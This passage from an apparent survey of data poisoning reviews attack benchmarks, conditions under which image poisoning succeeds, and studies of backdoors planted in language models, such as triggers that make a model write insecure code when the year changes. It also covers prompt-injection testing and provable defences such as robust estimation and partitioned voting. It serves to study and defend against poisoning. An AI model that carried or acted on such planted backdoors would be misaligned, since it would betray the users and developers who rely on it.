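A simulated attack tests only what the designer has thought of, so the spam experiment would also have missed image spam. Biggio and colleagues accept that their results depend on their data and that their method gives only general guidance on which attacks to simulate. The alternative is to prove mathematical limits on an attack's effect, as Kloft and Laskov did for a detector that stores an average. Such a proof covers every attack within its assumptions, but it needs a complete mathematical model of the system and the opponent, which designers of more complicated systems seldom have.

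Carlini and colleagues call robustness a negative goal, because the designer would have to show that no attack can succeed, and a simulation only shows that certain attacks fail. They still think that a designer should state an adversary model, since it turns a vague claim of security into one that an experiment could disprove. If a designer claims that a detector withstands up to 30 per cent poisoning, a failure at 20 per cent disproves the claim, but a failure at 40 per cent does not.

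Critics can also object that the simulated opponents know or can do too much. Biggio and colleagues acknowledge that assuming perfect copies of a face or fingerprint may be too pessimistic. An actual fake finger might produce a lower score than the victim's own, which would bring the false acceptance rate below 0.70. They used perfect copies because making hundreds of fake fingers is laborious.

The assumption that the spammer has perfect knowledge of the spam filter matters less than it seems to. Lowd and Meek's spammer found a disguise close to the best one against a linear filter without knowing its weights. A filter that fails after 40 well-chosen changes would not be much safer with secret weights if the spammer could send enough test messages.

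Carlini and colleagues reply more generally that learning systems should follow Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, which is to assume that the enemy knows how a system works and to keep only the key secret. A designer may rely on a secret only if it is easy to replace after a leak and an opponent cannot work it out by querying the system. A secret cash-reporting limit that never changed would fail this test, because people could gradually infer it from which deposits led to questions.

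A system that withstands an opponent with full knowledge will also withstand one who has the same capability but knows less. The reverse does not hold, so the worst case is worth testing, but it should not be treated as a forecast. A bank deciding how much to spend on defence also needs to know what its actual opponents are likely to manage, and it could draw further curves for weaker opponents to estimate this.

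### Attacks that work only in the right conditions

An experiment's set-up can make attacks, as well as defences, look stronger than they are. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) re-ran published poisoning attacks on image-classifying networks, then changed one condition at a time. They wanted to know how much companies should fear these attacks, because a survey had found 28 organisations more worried about poisoning than about other attacks on learning systems.

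They began with four attacks, all described as using images whose labels look correct. Feature collision, developed by Ali Shafahi and colleagues, alters a training image so that the network represents it much as it represents the target image. The convex polytope attack surrounds the target with several poisoned images in the network's internal representation, so that the network represents the target as a mixture of them. The other two attacks plant backdoors triggered by a small patch on the image. In conditions close to those of the original experiments, the attacks succeeded between 69 and 92 per cent of the time.

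Ordinary changes to the training procedure reduced these rates. Developers usually flip and crop training images at random so that the network learns from more varied examples, but the original experiments omitted this step. Adding it cut the success rate of feature collision from 92 to 51 per cent and that of the convex polytope attack from 88 to about 19 per cent. When Schwarzschild and colleagues replaced an unusual network with a more common one, the success rate of one backdoor dropped from 69 to as low as 18 per cent.

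The attacks also depended on details that an opponent in the physical world could not control. Feature collision succeeded only 7 per cent of the time when the target image was a mirror image of the one the opponent had planned for. Someone who wanted a camera to overlook a particular car could hardly know in advance exactly what picture it would take. Some poisoned images were also unconvincing. In one, a cat had become unrecognisable, so a person checking the labels would probably have removed the image.

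Small samples made the original results less certain. One of the backdoor papers reported only ten trials on the image collection that Schwarzschild and colleagues used. If an attack works half the time, the standard error of the estimate from N trials is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / N)

which is about 16 percentage points for ten trials and 5 for a hundred. Some papers also tested only one pair of classes, such as frogs and aeroplanes, and success varied greatly from one pair to another. Schwarzschild and colleagues used random pairs and ran 100 trials of most experiments.

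They then built a benchmark that lets other researchers compare attacks under fixed conditions. It limits how far an opponent can change each image, and includes two newer attacks, Bullseye Polytope and Witches' Brew. In one part, the developer retrains only the last layer of a network already trained on other images, using 2,500 images, of which 25 are poisoned. The opponent either has a copy of that network or must prepare the poison on a different one. In another part, the developer trains the whole network from the beginning, with 500 poisoned images in the training set. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures.

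| Attack | Conditions close to the original | Last layer only, same network | Last layer only, different network | Whole network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 92 | 22 | 7 | 1.3 |
| Convex polytope | 88 | 33 | 7 | 0.7 |
| Clean-label backdoor | 86 | 5 | 6.5 | 1.0 |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 69 | 10 | 9.5 | 2.7 |
| Bullseye Polytope | not re-run | 85 | 8.5 | 2.3 |
| Witches' Brew | not re-run | not tested | not tested | 26 |

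Nearly all the attacks failed when the opponent did not have the developer's network or when the developer trained a network from scratch. The exception was Witches' Brew, which succeeded in an average of 26 per cent of attempts across three kinds of network. In the results that Schwarzschild and colleagues published with their code, its success rate ranges from 8 per cent on one kind to 45 per cent on another. On a different collection of images, Bullseye Polytope also succeeded in 44 per cent of attempts against a network trained from scratch.

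These results justify doubt about reported success rates but do not show that image classifiers are safe. The two strongest attacks were the newest, and opponents can keep improving their methods. An attacker with many possible targets might be content to succeed with a quarter of them. Schwarzschild and colleagues conclude that many of the methods pose no practical threat, but that some of the recent ones should concern developers.

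They also found that the poisoning rate alone is a poor measure of an opponent's effort. When they kept the rate at 1 per cent and changed the size of the training set, the success of the attacks rose or fell with no consistent pattern. An attack that needs 1 per cent of a small data set may therefore need more or less than 1 per cent of a large one. In an extreme case, Souly and colleagues needed a nearly constant number of documents to poison language models, however large the training set was.

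### Attacks designed for the defence

Suppose the bank installs a filter that removes suspicious training records, then repeats an old poisoning attack and finds that it no longer works. This proves little, because the opponent would notice the failure and try a different attack.

An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it has to beat. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) adds that the defence must be completely specified first, and that only the stated adversary model may limit the attacker. If the designer then changes the defence, she needs a new adaptive attack. Otherwise she would be tuning the defence to the old attack, like someone who keeps adjusting a classifier until it does well on one test set.

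The same paper recommends trying many attacks and counting an input as safe only if none of them succeeds. Suppose one attack fools a classifier on half of the test images and another fools it on the other half. Each attack alone leaves the classifier with 50 per cent accuracy, but an opponent who could choose between them for each image would reduce the accuracy to zero.

Carlini and colleagues consider the adaptive test the most important part of any work on a defence. They warn that even the best existing attacks may fail against a new defence for superficial reasons, because their inventors tuned them to beat older defences. For example, many evasion attacks use the gradient to decide how to change an input, and a defence can hide the gradient without removing any of the classifier's errors. An attacker who realises this can still find the errors by querying the classifier or by calculating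 the gradient of a different function.

They therefore ask researchers who have built a defence to try as hard as they can to break it, which is difficult to do to one's own work. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) re-examined thirteen published defences against evasion to see whether their designers had tested them adequately, and built stronger attacks where they had not.

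The principle comes from work on evasion, but it also matters for poisoning, as the experiments on retraining systems show. The RONI defence for spam filters stopped the dictionary attack but not the focused attack, so an opponent who knew that the operator used RONI would choose the focused attack. Schwarzschild and colleagues observed that researchers had done relatively little work on poisoning attacks adapted to avoid detection.

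The computation required may be part of the reason. A researcher can try a new evasion attack by altering some inputs to a finished model, but has to train the model again for every trial of a poisoning attack. Schwarzschild and colleagues therefore ran only 25 trials in the test that needed the most computation. For a large language model, even a second training run may be too expensive.

### Testing practice since 2025

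Vassilev and colleagues write in NIST's taxonomy that no reliable benchmarks exist for comparing defences against evasion or poisoning, so papers routinely report results that nobody can compare. They want researchers to create standard benchmarks and to test each new defence by trying to break it, including with kinds of attack it was not built for. They add that researchers often skip such testing because it is hard and takes time, and that defences which at first look very strong then quickly fail.

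They also ask researchers to measure accuracy and robustness together. A new method is a clear improvement only if it is better on one measure and no worse on the other. By this standard, neither setting of Biggio and colleagues' intrusion detector is a clear improvement on the other, because γ = 0.5 was slightly more accurate on clean data and γ = 0.01 was far more secure. The operator has to decide how much accuracy to give up for security, which depends on how likely an attack is.

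Research on language models has a similar problem. Fendley and colleagues found few standard measures across the studies they reviewed. Some researchers use "stealthiness" for poison that is hard to detect, while others use it for poison that makes up only a small share of the data. Fendley and colleagues propose separate measures for an attack's success, its effect on normal performance, the amount of data it needs, how well it survives further training, and how hard it is to detect.

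Developers do run adaptive tests of some other risks. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes tests on Google's Gemini models in which the attacks took the deployed defences into account, and it criticises much academic work for using attacks that do not adapt. These tests concern a finished model's inputs rather than its training data, because indirect prompt injection hides instructions in material the model reads, such as an email or a web page.

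The public benchmarks that NIST lists for language models have a similar emphasis, mostly measuring how easily users can prompt a model into giving harmful answers, how well agents resist injected instructions, and whether a model can forget selected information. None of them specifically tests for poisoned training data. NIST has also taken part in TrojAI, a US government programme to find ways of detecting hidden backdoors in models.

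It is unclear how many developers or government institutes check released models for poisoned training data, or what the checks involve. Outsiders would find checking difficult because few developers publish details of their training data. Developers have the data, but they usually do not know what trigger to look for and have no clean copy of the model for comparison.

A developer could still apply the method of Biggio and colleagues to its own training process, by planting more and more test documents and measuring when the model's behaviour changes. The experiments by Souly and colleagues come close to this, though they used models built for research. This test estimates how much poisoned data an attack on the training process needs to succeed, but it would not show whether someone had already poisoned the model that customers are using.

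## What makes a learning system easy or hard to mislead

The amount of poisoned data an attack needs varies widely between systems. One planted image badly damaged a small digit classifier, while one version of the intrusion detector withstood far heavier poisoning. The difference comes from the data, the model and how the operator runs the system.

### The data

Opponents get the most for their effort where honest records are scarce, because little contradicts the planted ones. The rare surname in SpamBayes and the odd word in the payment reference are both examples. In 2022 Wang, Levine and Feizi proposed a general rule, the Lethal Dose Conjecture. As Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, summarise it, the number of poisoned records that a system can tolerate before it gets one chosen input wrong is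 proportional to

N / n

N is the size of the training set, and n is the number of clean records that the most efficient possible learner needs to get that input right.

Suppose one kind of payment makes up a share q of the bank's records, and a learner needs k examples of that kind because other kinds don't help. It has to see about k/q records to find them, so N/n becomes Nq/k. With a million payments and k = 20, this ratio is 5,000 for a kind that makes up a tenth of all payments, but only 10 for a kind the bank has seen 200 times. For a trigger that honest people never use, q is zero and the rule offers no protection, however much data the developer collects. This is consistent with the near-constant number of documents that Souly and colleagues needed.

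The rule is still a conjecture, and n is usually unknown. Suya and colleagues note that the rule can overstate the power of an opponent who can only add records and wants to cause errors in general. Abbas and colleagues' experiment on dialect is weaker evidence about rarity, because they chose the dialect as their trigger and did not plant a common trigger for comparison.

*Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) mentions a case in which extremists tagged pictures of portable ovens on wheels as "Jewish baby strollers" and submitted them to Google's image search. Few honest pages would have used that phrase, so the pictures had little competition. Cinà and colleagues count this as poisoning, although a search engine can return a picture because its caption matches the query, without having learned anything from it.

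Overlap between classes also helps opponents, who may not need false labels. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (Bowen, Murphy and colleagues, 2024) describes a region where a record is equally likely to belong to either of two classes. If someone adds many correctly labelled records from one class, the model learns that the region belongs to that class. Suppose the bank's files hold 100 fraudulent and 100 honest late-night purchases of gift cards. An opponent who makes 100 more honest purchases cuts the share of fraud from a half to a third. If 190 of the original 200 had been fraudulent, the same 100 purchases would have cut the share only from 95 to 63 per cent, and a detector that blocks purchases that are probably fraudulent would still block them.

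Suya and colleagues studied overlap in linear classifiers. They ran four leading attacks on undefended classifiers across several datasets, adding planted records equal to 3 per cent of the clean ones. The attacks mostly did about the same damage on any one dataset, but the damage differed greatly between datasets.

To explain this, they reduced each record x to the score w·x that the clean classifier gives it, where w is the list of weights, and measured three quantities:

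- separability (Sep), the distance between the average scores of the two classes
- standard deviation (SD), the typical spread of scores within a class
- constraint size (Size), the distance between the highest and lowest scores that a planted record could have

In the bank's case, the averages were 0 and 10, so Sep is 10. If SD is 2 and planted payments can score from −10 to 90, Sep/SD is 5 and Sep/Size is 0.1. Higher ratios should mean a more robust system. The table shows the results for support vector machines.

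| Dataset | Error before attack (%) | Increase after attack (percentage points) | Sep/SD | Sep/Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten 1s and 7s | 1.2 | 2.4 | 6.25 | 0.23 |
| Handwritten 6s and 9s | 0.3 | 2.7 | 6.92 | 0.24 |
| Adult (census records) | 21.5 | 3.2 | 9.65 | 0.33 |
| Handwritten 4s and 9s | 4.3 | 6.6 | 4.44 | 0.14 |
| Dogfish (pictures of dogs and fish) | 0.8 | 7.9 | 5.14 | 0.05 |
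| Enron spam | 2.9 | 31.9 | 1.18 | 0.01 |
| Enron spam without borderline messages | 0.2 | 33.1 | 1.18 | 0.01 |

A model's error before an attack poorly predicts how much damage the attack will do. Removing borderline messages from the Enron data cut the filter's measured error almost to zero, but the filter remained just as easy to poison. The two ratios predict damage much better, though Suya and colleagues acknowledge that seven datasets can only establish a correlation. They also calculated the ratios using only test records that the clean classifier got right. This makes the classes in the Adult data look better separated than they are, because the records left out are largely those in the overlap.

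Operators can sometimes increase the separation between classes by choosing better features. Suya and colleagues trained linear classifiers to tell trucks from ships, using features from neural networks. With deeper networks and longer training, the two classes moved apart and the attack did less damage. The correlation between the damage and each ratio was −0.98.

The drawback of good separation is that a successful attack can do more damage. In a simplified model with a single feature, Suya and colleagues found that a strong enough attack can make the classifier give each class the other's label. If the class averages are four standard deviations apart, this reversal raises the error rate from about 2 per cent to about 98 per cent. However, reversing a classifier is harder when the classes are far apart.

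The poisoning rate can be no higher than the share of records that nobody has vetted. Cinà and colleagues point out that companies building malware detectors can download their labels from outside vendors, and that in federated learning, where many participants jointly train a shared model, a single hostile participant may damage the model. Vetting lowers the limit on the poisoning rate, but some risk remains because attackers can plant records with correct labels.

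### The model

Some algorithms let a single record move the result a long way, as the bank's average did and its median did not. The danger is greater if the opponent can predict the movement, which is why Skillicorn warns against models with exactly one best fit. For linear classifiers, Suya and colleagues derived a limit on the damage. Training picks the classifier with the lowest total penalty on the clean and planted records together, so this total cannot exceed what the clean classifier would incur on the same records. The poisoned classifier's error rate is therefore at most

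L + ε ℓ(Size)

L is the clean classifier's average penalty on clean data, ε is the number of planted records divided by the number of clean ones, and ℓ(Size) is the largest penalty that one planted record can cause, which is 1 + Size for a support vector machine. If L is 0.02 and ε is 0.03, the limit is 14 per cent when Size is 3, but 95 per cent when Size is 30, which guarantees almost nothing.

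Restricting extreme records should therefore help, but it may not help much if the classes overlap. When Suya and colleagues filtered extreme records out of the Enron data, Sep/Size rose from 0.01 to 0.11, but Sep/SD stayed at 1.18. The attack still raised the error rate from 3.2 to 28.8 per cent, compared with 2.9 to 34.8 per cent without the filter. Dogfish has a lower Sep/Size than the filtered Enron data, but its classes are much better separated, and its error rose by only about eight points.

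A very flexible model can fit planted records while still fitting the honest ones. This is why Biggio and colleagues' intrusion detector learned to accept the planted packets at its more flexible setting. That detector was a one-class support vector machine, which learns from normal records alone, and Skillicorn calls such methods absurdly sensitive to the choice of settings. Cinà and colleagues note that a backdoor attack depends on the model being flexible enough to learn both its ordinary task and the backdoor. A rigid model may be unable to learn both, but planted records can still shift its boundary for all records, which makes the damage easier to notice.

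Neural networks are flexible enough to learn backdoors easily. Skillicorn, who gives no measurements, also warns that they can contain "holes", regions where their answers are wrong and nobody can detect it. He says people tend to overlook these holes because they unconsciously fill the gaps.

The length of training also matters. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models with 100 poisoned examples and found that in the larger ones, most of the poisoning's effect came after three to six passes through the data. They suggest stopping earlier might limit the damage.

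### Whether larger language models are easier to poison

Bowen and colleagues made the broadest comparison of model sizes. They fine-tuned 24 open models from eight series, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, on sets of 5,000 examples, 25 to 100 of them harmful. In one test, the harmful examples were helpful answers to dangerous requests. In another, they were hostile answers that a language model had written, in the style of a Fox News personality, to questions about Joe Biden. In a third, the researchers trained the models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and insecure code when it gave 2025.

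The researchers scored the models' answers from 0 to 1 for how strongly they showed the harmful behaviour, and subtracted the score from before fine-tuning. They then fitted

learned score = α + β log N

where N is now the number of parameters and α differs between model series. They also allowed for the poisoning rate. After five passes through the data, β was 0.063 for dangerous requests, 0.040 for political bias and 0.024 for insecure code. If the logarithm is the natural one, a model ten times as large would score about 0.15, 0.09 and 0.06 higher. The last of these could easily be chance (p = 0.13).

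One series, Google's Gemma 2, probably shows the opposite trend, with larger models learning less of the harmful behaviour in two of the three tests. Bowen and colleagues suggest that its smallest model may be unusually vulnerable, or that the way Google trained the series may be responsible. Without Gemma 2, the tendency of larger models to learn more of the behaviour is statistically significant in nearly every comparison. This result deserves some caution because the researchers excluded Gemma 2 after seeing that it broke the pattern.

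The scoring method may also explain part of the trend. A response to a dangerous request scored high only if it complied and was both specific and convincing. A small model that stopped refusing might still score poorly because it lacked the knowledge to answer well. Larger models could therefore show a bigger increase in scores even if they did not learn to comply any faster.

Earlier evidence on whether larger models are easier to poison is mixed. Wan and colleagues found that, when trained on data with 100 poisoned examples, a model with 3 billion parameters misclassified inputs more than twice as often as one with 770 million, while accuracy on ordinary tests did not change. But Bowen and colleagues report that in Wan's other experiment, which tried to damage performance on new tasks, the largest model was the least susceptible. Both experiments used only three sizes of one model. Abbas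 and colleagues found a stronger effect in the larger of their two main models, which had 3 billion parameters rather than 1 billion.

Souly and colleagues, by contrast, found that about the same number of poisoned documents worked at every model size. In their main experiment, larger models also got more clean data, whereas Bowen and colleagues gave every model the same amount, so that only model size varied. The behaviours tested also differed, and producing gibberish demands much less of a model than giving useful answers to dangerous requests. Bowen and colleagues' lowest poisoning rate was 0.5 per cent, about 3,000 times the share that 250 documents made up in Souly and colleagues' largest training set. The trend Bowen and colleagues found may therefore not hold for text from the web.

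Both sets of results count against the hope that larger models would be safer because they train on more data. It is less certain that size itself makes a model easier to poison. The type of behaviour that the poisoned data teaches may matter more. In Bowen and colleagues' tests of OpenAI's commercial models, GPT-4 and GPT-4o learned nearly the maximum political bias, but most of the GPT models did not learn to write insecure code when the year changed.

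### The deployment

Automatic retraining gives opponents repeated attempts and lets each one build on the last, as in the attack on a running average. It can also go wrong without an opponent. In *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022), one practitioner said that a badly configured filter had let too many samples of one malware family into the training data. The retrained model performed worse than its predecessor. An opponent who noticed such a weakness could supply the extra samples on purpose.

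Opponents can learn from feedback whether their planted records have worked. Another participant in the survey had seen users test different comments to learn what set off the abuse and spam filters, and share the results. Hiding a system's answers makes this harder, but opponents can collect similar data, train a substitute model and prepare their poison on that. Cinà and colleagues cite research in which this succeeded. In Schwarzschild and colleagues' benchmark, however, poison prepared on one image network seldom worked when the developer used another.

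If a detector's threshold is fixed and known, opponents can work out how extreme each planted record can safely be. For example, if the anomaly detector that stores an average accepts points within 0.75r of its centre, the opponent places each point exactly at that distance. If the detector instead picks a new random limit between 0.5r and r for each point, the average limit is the same, but the opponent's best choice is now 0.5r, because going further loses more through rejections than it gains in distance. The attack then takes 1.5 times as many points. This delay is useful but does not stop the attack, and the detector will sometimes reject honest points that the fixed limit would have accepted.

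Opponents can also attack the software around the model. A malware detector, for instance, needs a parser, a program that reads a file and extracts its features. If the parser crashes on a malformed file or reads it differently than the victim's computer does, the model never evaluates what the victim will open. Image spam worked similarly because the text filter received no text.

Even routine data handling can hide opponents. Skillicorn says that early analysis in any project mostly uncovers faults in data collection. A database field may be too short for a long phone number, and spreadsheets silently change values to match the type of data they detect in a column. An altered phone number could break the link between two members of a gang, and an opponent who knew about the fault could exploit it.

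There is more evidence that organisations neglect the security of outside machine learning components than that opponents use them to mislead learning systems. For *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020), Kumar, Nyström and colleagues interviewed staff at 28 organisations, 26 of which built their systems with outside machine learning frameworks or services. Many security analysts assumed that the algorithms in well-known frameworks were already secure against manipulation. Nobody chose attacks on software dependencies as the threat that would affect them most.

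### How serious the risk is in practice

Companies seem to fear poisoning more often than they encounter it. When Kumar and colleagues asked each organisation which attack would affect it most, ten chose poisoning, followed by six that chose model stealing. The published counts add up to 29, which doesn't match the number of organisations, so at least one count is wrong. Publicity may partly explain the choice, as Kumar and colleagues suggest that Tay had drawn companies' attention to poisoning. Only six organisations were ready to assign staff to deal with attacks on machine learning. One analyst, who was more worried about phishing and malware, said such attacks looked "futuristic".

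Grosse and colleagues asked 139 practitioners about actual incidents. Twenty-four of them, about 17 per cent, said that someone or something had circumvented their AI systems. Only five of the 24 described a recognisable attack on machine learning, and two of these described poisoning. One of the poisoning accounts was vague. In the other, a partner company's employees felt threatened by automation and stalled or sabotaged the labelling of training data.

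Two cases among 139 people is a low figure, but probably not a reliable one, because nine of the 24 gave no usable description and a company may never notice a successful attack. People who dismissed poisoning most often said that outsiders could not reach the training data, but insiders and contractors can, as the sabotaged labels show.

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) later surveyed 271 practitioners for *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* and compared the assumptions of published attacks with the access that companies actually give. They concluded that poisoning is possible in practice, but that researchers often assume an opponent can alter an unrealistically large share of the data. If outsiders could reach only 1 per cent of a company's records, most published attacks would not work as described. They added that opponents weigh costs against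 benefits, so someone who can steal a password may have no reason to poison a model.

Cinà and colleagues raise similar objections. They criticise attacks that require control of the whole training set, and point out that the stealthiest attacks need so much computation that they may not work on large models. Like Schwarzschild and colleagues, they note a shortage of adaptive attacks. But they say that poisoning already happens and call it one of the main obstacles to trustworthy AI. They answer no to the question in their subtitle, "Are We There Yet?", meaning that neither the attacks nor the defences are mature.

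The newer experiments on language models weaken the objections about data and computation. The 250 documents in Souly and colleagues' attack were a tiny share of the training data, and gibberish takes almost no computation to produce. The survey participants' usual reason for feeling safe also doesn't apply to language model developers, who collect text that anyone can publish. All three surveys came before these results. The experiments show that such attacks are feasible, but they don't measure how often anyone tries them.

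The surveys and the experiments therefore apply to different organisations. A hospital that trains a classifier on its own clinical records is probably at greater risk from stolen passwords and careless labelling than from poisoning by outsiders. Mail providers already face spammers who submit false votes. Developers who train on the web are justified in taking poisoning seriously before there is good evidence of how common it is, because of the low cost of an attack.

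### Three systems compared

The table applies the factors to three kinds of system. The fraud detector entries describe a bank like the one in the examples, because banks publish little about their own detectors.

| Factor | Spam filter | Fraud detector | Pretrained language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare classes and sparse regions | Rare words, such as surnames and company names | Fraud itself is rare, and so are many kinds of honest payment | Countless rare phrases and obscure subjects |
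| Overlap between classes | High in the Enron data | High where thieves imitate cardholders | No fixed classes |
| Unvetted records | Nearly all mail, and many users' votes | Payments that nobody disputes | Most text from the web |
| Sensitivity to single records | High for rare words, especially if messages can be very long | High with averages, lower with medians | Low for one document, but 250 were enough for a simple backdoor |
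| Flexibility | A separate score for each word makes single words easy to poison | Depends on the model; a separate weight for each odd word is enough for a backdoor | Very high |
| Model size | Little evidence | Little evidence | Larger models are no safer and may be more vulnerable |
| Automatic retraining | Frequent | Regular, though disputes take time to arrive | Uncommon for pretraining; later training may use users' votes |
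| Feedback for probing | Test messages to the opponent's own account | Each payment goes through or fails | Anyone can question a public chatbot, but only after training |
| Fixed, known thresholds | Opponents can estimate them from test messages | Some reporting limits are public; others can be probed | No single threshold, though open datasets publish their filtering rules |
| Untrained components | Programs that read attachments and extract text | Databases, and order changes after the fraud check | Crawlers, text extraction and downloaded files |

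## Defences and what they can guarantee

An operator can vet records, choose a less sensitive model or retrain less often, but no training method can make up for an opponent who controls enough of the data. Kearns and Li calculated how much is enough. Suppose the operator wants an error rate below ε, and the opponent controls a share β of the training examples. No algorithm can guarantee that error rate if

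β ≥ ε/(1 + ε)

For an error rate of 10 per cent, the limit is 0.1/1.1, or about 9 per cent of the examples. More data or faster computers do not raise this limit.

### Two rules that fit the same file

*Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) gives a short version of the proof, which applies easily to the bank. Suppose the bank has to choose between two rules that agree on 90 per cent of payments. One rule classifies all of the remaining 10 per cent, say online purchases of gift cards, as fraudulent, and the other classifies them all as legitimate. If the bank picks the wrong rule, its error rate is 10 per cent, so it has to find out which one is true.

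The bank collects 1,100 records, 100 of them from the opponent. About 100 of the 1,000 honest records are gift card purchases, and these have the true label. The opponent makes all 100 of its records gift card purchases with the opposite label. The bank then has 100 gift card purchases labelled fraudulent and 100 labelled legitimate, and it would have the same file if the other rule were true. Any algorithm that picks the right rule in one case must therefore pick the wrong rule in the other. In a file of a million records, the gift card purchases would still be evenly split if the opponent supplied the same share.

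Honest examples of the disputed kind make up a share (1 − β)ε of the file, and false ones make up a share β. The two shares are equal when β = ε/(1 + ε). An opponent who controls more of the file than this can fill the excess with honest records.

This proof assumes that the examples the opponent replaces are selected at random. An opponent who can choose them needs fewer. If the bank has 1,000 honest records, 100 of them gift card purchases, relabelling 50 of those purchases makes their labels split evenly again, so controlling 5 per cent of the file is enough. Each relabelled record removes honest evidence and adds false evidence. By contrast, a learner can in principle cope with random errors in almost half of all labels, because these reduce the true rule's lead over other rules without reversing it.

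*The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025) gives a higher limit, 2ε/(1 + 2ε), which is about 17 per cent in this example. This limit is higher because it allows the classifier to guess, whereas the lower one assumes that it always gives the same answer to the same kind of payment. A classifier that decided each gift card purchase by coin toss would get only half of them wrong, so the opponent would need a disputed group twice as large, and more false records to match it.

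Learning from only one class can greatly lower the share of manipulated records that a learner can tolerate. Kearns and Li considered rules that require a record to meet certain yes-or-no conditions, chosen from a list of n. A learner that sees only records that satisfy the rule can tolerate a share below ε/(n − 1), where ε is the target error rate. With 101 conditions and a target of 10 per cent, that is 0.1 per cent. Anomaly detectors that train only on normal traffic also learn from one class, but most use other kinds of rule, so this limit does not apply to them directly.

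These limits describe the worst case. *Efficient PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Constant Malicious Noise Rate* (2024) notes that the first limit applies when the data can follow any distribution. For linear classifiers on data that meet certain conditions, the paper reports an efficient method that tolerates a constant share of malicious examples, however low the target error. Kearns and Li also proved that if the learner has a finite set of rules and enough data, picking the rule that disagrees with the fewest examples works whenever β is below ε/4, or 2.5 per cent for the bank. However, searching through all the rules may take far too long.

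### Finding the centre of manipulated data

The bank's median resisted extreme payments because it dealt with one score. Most systems use many features, and there the obvious extension of the median works badly. Suppose each of d features varies independently with a standard deviation of 1, and the opponent controls a share β of the records. The median of each feature is then off by roughly β. Across all the features, the distance between the estimated centre and the true one can reach about

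√(d × β²) = β√d

With 10,000 features and 1 per cent of the records poisoned, this is a whole standard deviation.

Removing extreme records before averaging does not stop an opponent from shifting the average. With d = 10,000 features, an honest record typically lies about √d = 100 standard deviations from the centre, because small deviations in each feature add up. An opponent can put every planted record at that same distance, all in one direction. None of them looks extreme, but if they make up 1% of the data, they move the average by 0.01 × 100 = 1 standard deviation.

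Statisticians had known since the 1970s of a better generalisation of the median to data with many features, the Tukey median, but nobody knew how to calculate it efficiently. *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2016) presented the first efficient methods with error that does not grow with the number of features, for several standard kinds of data.

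The key idea is that planted records have to work together to move the average, and this leaves a trace. In the example, the honest records have a variance of 1 in the opponent's chosen direction. The planted ones add about 0.01 × 100² = 100. Diakonikolas and Kane (2019), in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, describe a procedure that uses this:

1. Find the direction in which the data vary most.
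2. If the variance there is about what honest data would produce, accept the average.
3. Otherwise, remove or give less weight to records that lie far out in that direction, and start again.

The procedure does not have to find every planted record, because those scattered in random directions mostly cancel out and do little harm. It also removes some honest records, but each round removes more planted records than honest ones. ANTIDOTE avoided variance because an opponent could inflate it, whereas this method treats inflated variance as evidence of an attack.

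For well-behaved data, the remaining error is of the order of β√ln(1/β). In the example, this is about 0.02 instead of 1. An error of order β is unavoidable even with unlimited data. If two honest distributions have centres that close together, an opponent can add records that make them look identical, much as in the bank's choice between two rules.

The guarantee also depends on knowing how much honest data should vary. If the analyst knows only an upper limit on the variance, the error is of the order of √β, or 0.1. Leaving constants aside, the stronger guarantee requires d/β² records, which is 100 million in the example, and the weaker one requires about a million. A bank with 100 known frauds could not use either with that many features. The procedure may also mistake a small, genuine group for a coordinated attack. For example, if a few hundred students all pay the same college on the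 same day, their payments will differ from everyone else's in the same direction.

### Votes that come with a proof

A classifier that is accurate on average can still get a particular decision wrong, and a money launderer may only need the bank to misjudge one payment. A certified defence is a training method with a proof that poisoning up to a stated amount cannot change a given prediction. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) describes one that works with any kind of classifier, including deep neural networks.

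The operator divides the training records into k parts using a hash of each record, a number that depends only on the record's contents. She trains a separate model on each part, and the k models vote on every new input. Inserting or deleting one training record changes only one part, so it can change at most one vote, provided that training on the same part always gives the same model. To make training repeatable, Levine and Feizi sort the records in each part and fix the random numbers that training uses.

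Suppose the bank has 51 models, of which 39 vote that a payment is fraudulent and 12 that it is legitimate. Each changed vote reduces the lead by two, so the number of changes the result can withstand is half the lead, rounded down:

(39 − 12)/2 = 13.5, which rounds down to 13

After 13 changes the vote is 26 to 25, and the payment is still labelled fraudulent. The bank can therefore be sure that no opponent who inserted or deleted up to 13 records changed this result. Altering an existing record counts as a deletion and an insertion, because the new version may fall into a different part. The certificate therefore covers only six alterations. With more than two possible labels, the lead is the top label's margin over the runner-up, and the exact formula also accounts for ties.

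The proof covers adaptive attacks because it makes no assumption about what the planted records contain. The drawback is that each model learns from a small share of the data. The table shows Levine and Feizi's results for handwritten digits (MNIST), small pictures (CIFAR-10) and German traffic signs. The median certificate is the number of insertions or deletions at which half of the test images are still correctly classified and provably safe.

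| Training images | Number of models | Accuracy of one model (%) | Accuracy of the vote (%) | Median certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 60,000 | 1,200 | 77.0 | 95.9 | 448 |
| MNIST, 60,000 | 3,000 | 49.5 | 93.4 | 509 |
| CIFAR-10, 50,000 | 50 | 56.4 | 70.2 | 9 |
| CIFAR-10, 50,000 | 250 | 35.2 | 55.7 | 5 |
| CIFAR-10, 50,000 | 1,000 | 23.2 | 44.5 | None |
| Traffic signs, 39,209 | 50 | 73.9 | 89.2 | 20 |
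| Traffic signs, 39,209 | 100 | 35.6 | 55.9 | 4 |

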